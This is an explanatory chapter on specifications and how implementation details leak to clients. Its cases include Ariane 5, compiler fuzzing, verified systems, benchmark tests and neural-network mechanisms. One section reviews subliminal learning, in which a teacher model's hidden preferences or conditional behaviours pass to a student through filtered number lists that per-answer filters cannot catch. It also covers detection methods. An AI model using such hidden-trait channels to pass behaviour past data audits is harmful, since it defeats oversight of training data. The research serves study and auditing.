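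Many languages have a table that stores values under keys, and a loop over the table has to visit the keys in some order. If the specification leaves that order open, programmers may still come to rely on the order an implementation happens to produce. Language designers have dealt with this in two opposite ways. Go's designers deliberately made the order vary from one loop to the next, so that programmers who relied on it would find out early. In Python, a new implementation in 2016 happened to keep the keys in the order they were added, and the language's designers made this a promise two years later. Go's implementers therefore remain free to change how the table works. Python programs can safely rely on the order, but every future implementation has to preserve it.

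Implementation details can also leak to clients that were not written to rely on them. In 2002, the programmer Joel Spolsky proposed a *law of leaky abstractions*, which holds that every abstraction of any complexity leaks to some degree. One of his examples is a large two-dimensional array. Adding up its numbers gives the same total whether the program goes along the rows or down the columns, but one direction can be far slower because the computer stores neighbours in that direction far apart in memory.

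Another of his examples is TCP, the protocol that computers use to send data reliably over the unreliable internet. If somebody cuts the network cable, no implementation of TCP can deliver anything, so a more useful specification would describe what the client will see when delivery fails. For the array, changing the specified results would not help, and the remedy is again to specify performance.

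By Hyrum's law, clients of a widely used module will come to depend on all of its observable behaviour, so a complete list of the observations that matter to them would include everything. A specification doesn't have to promise everything on that list. It can name some behaviours that clients may not rely on, and implementers can vary those on purpose, as Go does with the iteration order of maps. Testing a client with several correct implementations has a similar effect, because a client that depends on an incidental behaviour of one is likely to fail with another.

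### Numbers that pass on a preference

A client's programmer usually knows roughly what the client can observe. This is much harder to know when one neural network learns from the outputs of another. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), for example, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a language model, the *teacher*, that it loves owls, and then had it continue short lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything besides numbers in the requested format, and trained a *student*, a copy of the same model without the instruction, on the rest. The student often named the owl when asked for its favourite animal, although none of those answers mentioned owls.

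*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical prompt that lists 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711 and asks for up to ten more numbers with at most three digits each. Almost any numbers would do, so the request leaves the teacher much the same freedom as a specification that allows any bit. The teacher's choices still depend on its instruction, and this dependence affects what the student learns in training.

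How much the student picks up depends heavily on the training method. *Low-rank adaptation* (LoRA) leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them, whose size depends on a number called its rank. Full fine-tuning changes all the weights. When Feng and colleagues trained a student on about 25,800 examples from a teacher that had been told to love cats, the student named the cat 87% of the time after LoRA at rank 1, but only 3% after full fine-tuning.

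*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) had drawn a stronger conclusion from this kind of contrast, that the effect is an artifact of LoRA. It found that the effect was weak at very low and very high ranks and disappeared with full fine-tuning. Feng and colleagues attribute the weakness at low ranks to using one learning rate for all ranks. When they tuned the rate for each rank, the preference transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. It also transferred strongly with full fine-tuning on 500,000 examples. The effect therefore doesn't seem to be only an artifact of LoRA, at least for simple preferences.

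A more robust finding from Nief and colleagues is that the effect can depend on the wording around the question. They trained a student to prefer wolves, using the model's standard opening instruction. At one rank, the student's answers contained "wolf" 50.4% of the time with that instruction but only 12.9% without any, compared with 8.9% for the original model. Someone who tested the student without the instruction could easily conclude that the training had no effect.

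### The shared starting model

Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between copies of the same model but not between different models, such as from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical explanation is that if a teacher and a student start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves its weights in a direction aligned with the teacher's. This can happen even when the outputs have nothing to do with the preference.

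Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific account in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. They averaged the difference between the teacher's activations with and without the instruction to get a *steering vector*, a fixed list of numbers to add to the activations. Training on the numbers the teacher generated gave the student a very similar vector. Removing the vector from the teacher while it generated those numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect on the student. Intervening on the student's own vector after training removed over half of the trait. On this account, transfer between different models is weak because the vector for "loves owls" affects unrelated outputs, such as numbers, differently in each model.

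The condition is not absolute. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, used small language models called Pythia, which allowed them to vary the starting weights and the order of the original training data separately. They counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every student in a control group, and measured how much those students had gained over matched controls:

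| Teacher and student | Students that beat every control | Median gain among them, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |

Transfer can occur without a shared starting model, but the effect is usually tiny. The strongest transfers between different Pythia models often came after long training that also made the students worse at language. But Tang and colleagues found that pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage when the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for every possible next word.

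To find where in the numbers the signal lies, Tang and colleagues also replaced each number with a random one, keeping every number as frequent as in a sample of the teacher's answers. In the Pythia models, this kept 40% to 92% of the effect, which means much of the signal was in how often the teacher used each number. In the OLMo models, it kept only 5% to 36%. Cloud and colleagues had found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in a larger model. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) explains such results by treating the teacher as close to a random network, whose outputs lose their signal after small changes, but that explanation fits the Pythia results poorly.

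Whichever account is right, a filter that inspects answers one at a time checks a trace property, so it can't detect a difference in frequencies that exists only across many answers. A single list of numbers from a teacher with the instruction could equally well have come from a teacher without it.

A student model can pick up skills and conditional behaviors from a teacher's outputs, as well as preferences. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in text and collected its answers to unrelated requests. Training a student on 11,000 of these answers raised its letter-counting score from 27.3% to 59.8%, while the teacher scored 95.2%. In another experiment, the teacher answered in French if the prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's numbers answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names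 and on none with men's names. Some of their experiments needed a more informative form of training, in which the student learned from the teacher's 32 most likely next words at each position. No student matched its teacher.

Better tools can sometimes detect what a filter misses. In *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer*, Jürß and Liò (2026) studied a related effect in ordinary text from which a filter had removed every explicit reference to the hidden topic. They converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, subtracted the numbers for clean answers, and compared the difference with many candidate topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, their method scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when they knew which model was the teacher, and 0.46 when they did not.

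The obvious specification for safe training data, like the secrecy requirement, would be that each output has the same probability whether or not the teacher has the trait. Checking this would require a version of the teacher without the trait, which may not exist if nobody knows the trait is there. Feng and colleagues recommend that auditors also consider how developers will train on the data, because the same data can pass on almost nothing under one training method and a strong preference under another.

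## How well do module summaries work in large software?

People who maintain large programs have to rely on descriptions of modules even when the descriptions are unproven or incomplete. Their experience shows how often the descriptions hold and what goes wrong when they don't. Programmers write some of these descriptions, and tools compute others directly from the code.

### How a tool summarises a procedure

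A *static analysis* tool examines a program's code without running it, for example to find places where the program might use a file after closing it. Most of these tools work on procedures, which are named pieces of code that other code can call. Suppose procedure 1 calls procedure 2 twice, procedure 2 calls procedure 3 twice, and so on down to procedure 21. A tool that reanalyzed a procedure at every call would analyze procedure 21 about a million times (2²⁰). If it instead summarizes each procedure once, starting with procedure 21, and reuses the summary at every call, it needs only 21 summaries and uses them 40 times in total.

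Micha Sharir and Amir Pnueli set out this approach in 1981. Their summary is a function from the facts a tool has established when a procedure starts to the facts it can establish when the procedure ends. This also prevents the common error of mixing up separate calls to the same procedure. Suppose a procedure just returns its argument, and a program calls it once with 0 and once with 5. A tool that treats the procedure as one shared stretch of code may combine the two calls and report that either could return 0 or 5. With the summary "the result equals the argument", it gets 0 for the first call and 5 for the second. If a procedure calls itself, the tool starts from the assumption that the procedure never returns, computes a summary, and repeats the calculation until the summary stops changing.

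Such a function could need an enormous table, because a tool that tracks whether each of 20 variables might contain text from an outsider has 2²⁰ combinations to consider. Thomas Reps, Susan Horwitz and Mooly Sagiv showed in 1995 that a small diagram is enough if the tool can work out the effect on each fact separately and then combine the results. The summary is then a set of arrows from facts at the start of the procedure to facts at the end. For a procedure that swaps *a* and *b*, one arrow leads from "*a* may contain outside text" at the start to "*b* may contain outside text" at the end, and another leads from *b* at the start to *a* at the end. With one extra point at each end to handle facts that the procedure creates itself, 20 facts need at most 21 × 21 = 441 arrows.

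Memory is harder to summarise, because a program can create any number of records and a procedure usually uses only a few. In 2009, Cristiano Calcagno, Dino Distefano, Peter O'Hearn and Hongseok Yang published a method called *bi-abduction*, which works out a procedure's precondition as well as its postcondition. At each call, the tool compares what it knows about memory, *A*, with the precondition of the called procedure, *P*. It then solves

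*A* ∗ *M* ⊢ *P* ∗ *F*

for *M* and *F*. The star joins descriptions of separate parts of memory, and ⊢ means that the left side implies the right. *M* is what the tool still needs to assume, and *F* is the memory that the call won't touch.

Suppose a procedure *finish*(*x*) creates a record at *y* and then calls *close*(*x*), which requires an open file at *x*. Before the call, the tool has derived only that there is a record at *y*, so *M* is "there is an open file at *x*" and *F* is "there is a record at *y*". The tool adds *M* to the precondition of *finish* and keeps *F* in its description of the state after the call. If another procedure closes a file and then passes it to *finish*, the tool can report the mistake from the summary of *finish* alone.

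This work led to Infer, a tool that Facebook has used since it bought the researchers' company in 2013. Distefano and three Facebook colleagues reported in 2019 that Infer was running on tens of millions of lines of code, and that developers had fixed over 100,000 of the problems it reported before the code reached users. Summaries make this practical because after a change, Infer only has to redo the summaries of the changed procedures and any that depend on them, so it can report problems while colleagues are still reviewing the change. Developers fixed about 70% of the problems reported during review, but almost none when the same analysis ran overnight and they received lists of problems. These figures show that the summaries are useful, but they don't measure how many mistakes the summaries miss.

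### Allowing too much or too little

Let *R* be the set of results a procedure can return and *S* the set its summary allows. The table uses a procedure that squares a whole number from 0 to 3, so *R* is {0, 1, 4, 9}.

| Relation | Example of *S* | What a reader can safely conclude | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* ⊆ *S* (allows too much) | Every whole number from 0 to 9 | The result is never 10 | A false warning about a client that fails on 5 |
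| *S* ⊆ *R* (allows too little) | 1 and 4, from two test runs | The result can be 4 | No warning about a client that fails on 9 |
| *S* = *R* (exact) | 0, 1, 4 and 9 | Both of these | Neither of these |

An *over-approximation* is a summary that allows everything the code can do and possibly more, just as a specification allows everything that an implementation refining it can do. Safety checks can use such a summary to prove that something never happens. A summary that includes only some of the code's possible behaviors can be used only to prove that something does happen.

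*Interval analysis*, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s, over-approximates by keeping only the lowest and highest possible value of each variable. To subtract one interval from another, it uses the rule

[*a*, *b*] − [*c*, *d*] = [*a* − *d*, *b* − *c*].

If *x* is between 0 and 10, the rule puts *x* − *x* between 0 − 10 = −10 and 10 − 0 = 10. The true answer is always 0, but the intervals don't record that both numbers are the same *x*.

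The rule is as tight as possible, because a procedure that subtracts any two numbers between 0 and 10 can return anything from −10 to 10. It loses precision only when a client passes the same variable twice. The summary "the result is the first argument minus the second" would keep the connection between the arguments and give 0, but a tool that keeps every connection between variables soon has far too much to store and compare.

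No tool can compute exact summaries for all programs. For any program *Q*, we can write a procedure that runs *Q* and then returns 1. Its exact summary contains the result 1 if *Q* stops and no results if it doesn't, so a tool that could always compute exact summaries could determine whether *Q* stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program. A tool that always finishes must therefore produce some summaries that include impossible results or omit possible ones.

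### Why a client fails

Suppose a client fails although its programmer followed the module's description. There are three likely causes, which the queue can illustrate:

- *A wrong summary.* The description doesn't match what the module does, or what people need it to do. An example is a "queue" that returns the newest item first.
- *A false assumption.* The description is true under a condition that doesn't hold. A correct queue with four slots fails a client that adds a fifth item.
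- *A missing observation.* The description is true and its conditions hold, but the client needs something that the description doesn't cover. A correct queue can be too slow for a music player.

Testing the queue more on its own could find the first problem. It would probably not find the second, which depends on the client, or the third unless the tester also measured time.

### A guidance unit from an older rocket

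On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 39 seconds after its ignition sequence began. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measured the rocket's movements and sent the data to the main computer. Engineers had reused the system and nearly all its software from Ariane 4.

One instruction in this software converted a 64-bit number, related to the rocket's horizontal velocity, into a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only values from −32,768 to 32,767. On Ariane 4, the number stayed well inside that range during the first 40 seconds of flight. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, so the number grew too large and the conversion failed. The unit then shut down its processor, as its specification required. The backup unit, with identical hardware and software, had failed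 in the same way about 0.05 seconds earlier. The main computer treated the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred.

"Returns the same number in 16 bits" correctly describes the conversion as long as the number fits. The engineers looked for values that might not fit, identified seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, reasoning that these variables were physically limited or had a large margin of safety. That reasoning was wrong for the horizontal velocity. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check it, and the project partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification. Interval analysis could have revealed the danger, but only if somebody had supplied the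 new range of velocities.

Ariane 5 didn't need the result of this calculation. The calculation belonged to a function that aligned the unit before lift-off and then kept running so that an Ariane 4 crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown. Ariane 5 prepared for launch differently and didn't need this feature. The function failed about ten seconds before it was due to stop.

Testing missed the problem partly because the engineers ran their many simulations of complete flights with software models of the two units instead of the real ones. They had technically valid reasons, such as the difficulty of making test signals precise enough, and they considered the units already qualified. The inquiry concluded that including the real units could have exposed the failure. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, they reproduced the whole chain of events.

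The main cause was a false assumption about the range of an input. The rule that the unit should shut down after any error rested on another false assumption. The designers had random hardware faults in mind, and an identical backup helps with those but not with a design error that both units share. Among other changes, the inquiry recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, stating every restriction on a unit's use, and having sensors keep sending their best estimates after an error.

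### Random programs for compilers

A compiler is a module whose clients are programs, and its specification is the standard for the programming language. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested C compilers against this specification using Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. The C standard lists 191 kinds of undefined behaviour, after which a program has no meaning, and 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour, where the compiler may choose. Every program Csmith generates has a single correct output, because Csmith avoids undefined behaviour and ensures that the compiler's unspecified choices don't affect the result.

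The researchers compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared a number calculated from the program's final variables. If one compiler disagreed with the others, it was probably wrong. This method, called *differential testing*, doesn't require knowing the right answer in advance. It can't detect an error that all the compilers share, and if most of them share an error, the correct compiler could in principle be taken for the wrong one.

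Over three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. For example, one version of GCC, a widely used compiler, translated a comparison so that 1 came out greater than 255. The language standard was therefore a wrong summary of what the compilers did with these programs.

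The group also tested CompCert, the verified compiler that the mCertiKOS team later adapted for its kernel. They found that bugs in its unverified parts made it silently produce incorrect code. Yang and colleagues point out that compiler proofs usually leave out parsers, libraries and file handling, and that the formal description of a language can contain mistakes.

Compilers have improved since then. In 2019, John Regehr, one of Csmith's authors, ran a million of its tests overnight on LLVM, another major compiler system, and found no crashes or wrong code. But that result covers only the kinds of program Csmith generates. The 2011 version generated programs without strings, floating-point numbers or recursive procedures, and it put safety checks around much of their arithmetic. After years of fixes, the remaining bugs will mostly be ones that such programs can't trigger.

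### Bugs around verified code

*Distributed systems* run on several computers that exchange messages, so they must handle lost messages and machine failures. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs. They read the code and specifications, tested the programs with faulty networks and disks, and checked whether bugs from one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs in more than eight months of work.

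| Where the bug was | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 2 | A property that clients need was missing from the specification |
| Verification tools | 3 | A tool reported success after the prover had crashed |
| Unverified code that connects the system to the network and disk | 11 | A server applied a duplicated message twice |
| Protocols (the rules by which the computers agree) | 0 | |

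The empty last row is good evidence for verification, since the researchers had looked for protocol bugs. They also sampled a year of bug reports from four unverified systems and found that 12 of the 555 bugs were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. The comparison is indirect, as Fonseca and colleagues acknowledge, because the unverified systems were much larger and had many more features and real users. Even so, a verified part can break its specification only if its developers make a mistake in the code and another mistake, in the specification or the tools, that happens to hide it.

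Most of the 11 bugs in the connecting code involved false assumptions. Chapar's algorithm assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by UDP, a protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. If the network duplicated an old update, a server could apply it again over a newer one. A client could then see the reply to a request but not the request itself. Chapar's developers answered that the guarantee still held if the communication behaved as they had specified. That is true, but the guarantee would not protect a user whose network behaved differently.

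One of Verdi's crashes came from memory use that its proof didn't cover. When a server had been offline long enough to fall more than 500,000 requests behind, another server had to list everything it had missed. The verified procedure that made the list called itself once per entry, and each unfinished call took up memory. The list would have been correct, but the memory for calls ran out and the server making the list crashed.

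Clients of a system like IronFleet generally expect it to carry out each request exactly once, even if the network delivers the request twice. IronFleet's code did this, but its specification didn't require it. When researchers changed seven lines to switch off the check for duplicates, the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers already knew about the gap and did not consider it a bug, because they understood the promised guarantee differently. They added a comment to clarify what they meant. A programmer who thought the guarantee covered duplicate requests could have written a client that charged someone twice.

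Fonseca and colleagues recommend testing specifications as well as code. One of their tools randomly disables pieces of a verified program. If the program still passes verification, the specification didn't require what the disabled code did. They also wrote tests for the connecting code alone, and their tools together could detect 13 of the 16 bugs. The verified compiler CompCert also had bugs, and they count 11 that Csmith found.

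Programmers of production systems often verify a model of a protocol and then write the code separately, so there is also a gap between the model and the code. Antithesis, which sells testing tools, argues that a verified model is a great starting point, but that the finished code is only as reliable as its programmers' assumptions. The company has a commercial interest in that view, but the results from Chapar and Verdi support it.

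### Updates to libraries

A *library* is a module that many independent programs share, and its developers keep changing it. Under *semantic versioning*, the version number is a very short summary of each change. Developers who go from version 2.3 to 2.4 are promising that existing clients will still work, while a change from 2.4 to 3.0 means that they may not.

*Breaking Bad?* (2021), by Lina Ochoa and colleagues, checked how well library authors kept this promise in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java libraries. Of all upgrades, 83.4% followed the rules. But 20.1% of the releases that should have been safe contained a *breaking change*, such as the removal of a method that clients could call. That share fell from 67.7% in 2005 to 16.0% in 2018.

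Only 7.9% of clients were affected by a breaking change in a library they used. Most clients never used the changed part, but those that did were very likely to break. A client's programmer therefore can't learn much from a version number alone. The programmer also needs to know which parts of the library the client uses, which a procedure-level analysis can identify.

The study compared what libraries declare, such as the names of methods and the types of their inputs. It would not count a release that changed the values a method returns but left every declaration the same. By Hyrum's law, some clients will rely on the old values, so the share of clients that break for any reason is probably higher than 7.9%.

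### Tests that reject correct programs

Few programs have formal specifications, but many have test suites, and programmers often treat a suite as the specification. A suite constrains a program only on the inputs in its tests, so a program can pass and still behave wrongly on any other input. A suite can also reject programs that do what people asked for.

This second fault matters for measuring AI systems, because benchmarks of programming ability usually count a task as solved if the tests pass. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 such tasks, drawn from problems users reported in 12 open-source Python projects. The AI model receives the problem description and the code from before the repair, but not the tests. It succeeds only if its version of the code passes all the tests.

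In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported an audit of 138 of these tasks, which the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138:

- In 35.5%, the tests required details of the implementation that a correct solution didn't need.
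- In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

In one task from the first group, the description called for diagrams showing the types written in the code. The tests imported a function named *get_annotation*, a name that the original programmer had invented and that wasn't in the description. Any solution that used another name failed before the tests ran. Parnas made the same kind of mistake when he specified the order of the rotated lines. In a task from the second group, the original repair had fixed three problems and the tests checked all three, but the description covered only one.

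OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% fault rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The audit found 82 faulty tasks, so at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are faulty. The true share could be higher, because this round didn't cover the other 362 tasks.

OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a setting called *edit_only* that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had introduced it. The model had apparently learned the unstated part of the specification from its training data. A model could therefore pass because it had seen the original repair, or fail because it had solved the stated problem in a different way.

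Repairing such a benchmark is difficult. When OpenAI assembled the 500 tasks in 2024, three experts had reviewed each candidate. In February OpenAI recommended using SWE-Bench Pro instead, but its later audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% of the tasks in that benchmark were broken too. OpenAI has an interest in how people judge its models, but the research group Epoch AI also labels the older benchmark "Flawed" in its *SWE-bench Verified*.

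### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

A much larger test suite served as a specification in May 2026, when Jarred Sumner had AI agents translate Bun, a tool that runs and packages JavaScript programs, from Zig into Rust. Programmers have to release memory by hand in Zig, and mistakes in doing so had caused many crashes and leaks in Bun's 535,496 lines of code. Rust's compiler rejects many of those mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) reports that the translation took 11 days and estimates that three engineers would have needed about a year. He works at Anthropic, which owns Bun and made the Claude models that did the translation.

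Bun's tests were written in TypeScript and checked Bun from outside, so the same tests could run on both versions. On one Linux system, the suite contained 60,624 tests, which made 1,386,826 checks. Up to 64 copies of Claude worked at a time. One copy translated a file, at least two others looked for faults in the translation, and another corrected them. Sumner merged the new code after the whole suite had passed on all six platforms, and he checked that no tests had been skipped.

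The translation still introduced 19 known faults, all of which the team has since fixed. The table describes four of them.

| Code involved | What differed between the versions | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| A check that also updated some data | Zig always performs the update; Rust removes the whole check from release builds | Live updating of web pages failed in some projects |
| Text with an odd number of bytes | The Zig code ignored the last byte; the Rust function stopped the program | Bun crashed while reading the text |
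| A table of long filenames | The translation had a temporary block size of 64 instead of 2,048 | The limit fell from 8.4 million names to 270,272, and real projects reached it |
| Colour markers in messages | Zig replaced the markers before inserting names; the translation did so afterwards | A stray letter appeared after package names |

Most of the 19 came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In the first row, the translation treated Rust's *debug_assert!* as equivalent to Zig's *assert*. The two behave alike in a debug build, which programmers use during development. The summary "this checks a condition" was too coarse because it left out whether the check runs at all in the version users receive.

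The tests missed the other three faults because none covered the right case, such as an odd number of bytes or a project with enough filenames. Over a million checks didn't help, since a suite can test many similar inputs and still miss the one that matters. The old program was a fuller specification than its tests because it produced an output for every input. Running both versions on the same random inputs, as Yang and colleagues did with compilers, might have found the fault with odd-length text. The team has since added continuous random testing of the parts of Bun that read files and code. This testing has run those parts 100 billion times and led to about 15 repairs.

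One test failed because the new Rust version of Bun could read a file that the old version couldn't. The file had 25,000 levels of nested brackets, and the test required an error message because the old version would run out of call-stack memory before it reached the innermost brackets. The Rust version used less of that memory, so it read the file without an error. The test was meant to check that Bun didn't crash, but it required an error caused by a limit of the old implementation.

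The test suite had also missed serious bugs in the original. The Rust version fixes 128 bugs that are still present in the last Zig release. In that release, every call to one of Bun's main functions used about 3 megabytes of memory that was never freed. After 2,000 calls, the old version occupied 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609. Both versions returned the results their callers requested, so checking only the results would not have revealed the difference.

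Sumner's account is the main evidence for this, and "known" faults are only those that somebody has noticed. The new version has had plenty of use, though. Sumner reports that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, has included it since 17 June 2026 and that hardly anyone noticed the change. In July, Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code on his computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files. This confirms that the Rust version had reached users, but doesn't show how many faults they had met.

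## Does what a module does reveal how it works?

Insertion sort and selection sort meet the same specification by different routes, so a client that receives only the sorted array can't tell which of them ran. People still often infer a mechanism from a function. With all its premises stated, the inference looks like this:

1. The module gives the right answer for every input.
2. A certain procedure would give the same answers.
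3. No other procedure would give them.
4. So the module uses that procedure.

The third premise, that no other procedure would give the same answers, usually goes unstated, and it is false for sorting. A more defensible version is that no other *likely* procedure would give those answers. That can be reasonable when a person wrote the module, since most programmers choose from a few textbook methods. Nobody has a comparable list of the methods that training is likely to produce in a neural network.

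Extra observations, such as timing, can narrow down which algorithm a module uses. On a list of 1,000 numbers that is already in order, insertion sort makes 999 comparisons and selection sort makes 499,500, so a client that can time the call can tell them apart. But bubble sort, which swaps neighbours that are out of order and stops after a pass without swaps, also makes 999 comparisons on that list, so a fast result rules out selection sort but doesn't show that the module uses insertion sort.

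### The clock and the pizza

Small networks trained on *modular addition* are the best-studied test of this inference. They add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by a fixed number, as on a clock face, where 8 + 6 gives 2. Most experiments use a prime such as 59 instead of 12. There are then only 59² = 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can check every answer.

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues worked out how one such network did this. Later that year, Zhong, Liu and colleagues showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can use a different procedure. They called Nanda's procedure the *clock* and the new one the *pizza*. Both begin by placing each number on a circle. With 12 numbers, 8 sits at 240 degrees, with coordinates (−0.5, −0.87), and 6 sits at 180 degrees, with coordinates (−1, 0).

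The clock adds the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

- cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b* = 0.5 − 0 = 0.5
- sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b* = 0.87 + 0 = 0.87

The point (0.5, 0.87) is at 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The pizza averages the two points instead, which gives (−0.75, −0.43). This point is inside the circle, in the direction of 210 degrees, halfway between the two inputs. Doubling that angle gives 420 degrees, which is the same direction as 60. The network can do the doubling without multiplying anything, because |cos *t*| − |sin *t*| is close to cos 2*t* for every angle *t*. If the average has coordinates *x* and *y*, the doubled point is roughly:

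- first coordinate: |*x*| − |*y*| = 0.75 − 0.43 = 0.32
- second coordinate: (|*x* + *y*| − |*x* − *y*|)/√2 = 0.61

This is at about 63 degrees, and the nearest number is still 2. Absolute values suit these networks because their neurons use ReLU, a function that keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Two such neurons can produce |*x*|, with one handling positive *x* and the other negative *x*.

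Both procedures then give each candidate answer *c* a score, and the highest score wins. If *a*, *b* and *c* stand for angles, the clock's score is cos(*a* + *b* − *c*), while the pizza's score is

|cos((*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*a* + *b* − *c*).

The extra factor is the length of the average, which is 0.87 for 8 and 6 but zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle. The averages of 10 and 4 and of 9 and 3 are both exactly at the centre, so the pizza method can't give them different answers using one circle, although the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 0. Networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle of a pizza network, it got 32.8% of the answers right. With three circles it got 91.4% right, while a clock network with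 three circles got all of them right.

The pizza network had *constant attention*. Transformers are the kind of network behind language models. Their attention heads normally weight each position according to the input, which lets the network multiply one input by another. With constant weights, it can only add them. For each circle in this network, the pizza formula accounted for about 99% of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula.

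Zhong and colleagues also made small changes to the network's representation of each input. Since the pizza algorithm uses only the average of the inputs, changing either one should affect an output score in the same way. On a scale where 1 means identical effects, the similarity was 0.99 for the network with constant attention and 0.33 for the one with ordinary attention. They then mixed the two kinds of attention in different proportions. As the share of ordinary attention increased, networks switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock, with wider networks switching at a higher share.

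All these networks learned the same function perfectly, so the third premise fails here too. Some used procedures other than the clock and the pizza. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers passed the test for circular representations. Others arranged the numbers along a line or a three-dimensional curve, and Zhong and colleagues didn't explain how those networks worked. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) nevertheless describes the circle as a robust regularity across seven studies, including this one. The strict test may explain some of the discrepancy.

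A client that can see the scores as well as the answers has some evidence about the mechanism. If the correct answer gets a lower score when the two inputs are far apart, that suggests the pizza algorithm. Zhong and colleagues define the pizza algorithm by this pattern rather than by the circuit that produces it. Their account of the mechanism also contains a black box. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they ran one layer on every possible input to confirm that it doubles the angle, which doesn't show how the layer does it.

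### One algorithm for both?

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that clocks, pizzas and simpler networks all use one abstract algorithm. The algorithm is based on the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets us split a sum into smaller sums. To find 8 + 11 with a modulus of 15, we can work out the sum's remainder when divided by 3, which is 1, and by 5, which is 4. The numbers below 15 that leave 1 when divided by 3 are 1, 4, 7, 10 and 13, and those that leave 4 when divided by 5 are 4, 9 and 14. Only 4 is in both lists, so the answer is 4.

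A prime such as 59 can't be split like this, but a network can do something similar with waves. Each circle has a *frequency*, the number of times the numbers 0 to 58 go round it. Each circle gives high scores to several candidates, including the correct answer, but only the correct answer scores high on every circle. The table uses the frequencies 17, 3 and 44, which Zhong and colleagues found in their pizza network. It weights them equally and leaves out the pizza's extra factor.

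| Candidate | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 4 too high | 0.57 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 1.86 |
| 7 too high | 0.99 | −0.62 | 0.19 | 0.56 |
| 20 too high | 0.08 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 1.94 |

Each circle has a wrong candidate that it can hardly distinguish from the correct answer, but no wrong candidate has a total above 1.94.

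McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of random frequencies needed to separate the answers this well grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In their experiments, the number that networks learned grew in the same way. They also found that almost every neuron in the first layer closely follows the sum of one wave in *a* and one wave in *b*, and that replacing the neurons with such sums usually left the accuracy unchanged. Later layers of transformers also needed waves in *a* + *b*. With a modulus of 66, which is not prime, the networks tended to learn frequencies that split the numbers into exact groups, as in the theorem.

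Networks with a single hidden layer and no learned representation of the inputs don't fit the logarithmic pattern. They learn every available frequency, which would be 29 for a modulus of 59. McCracken and colleagues don't know why adding a layer or a learned representation reduces the number so much.

They use "abstract algorithm" to mean a template that can be implemented in different ways, and they accept that clocks and pizzas may implement it very differently. So their claim is compatible with what Zhong and colleagues found.

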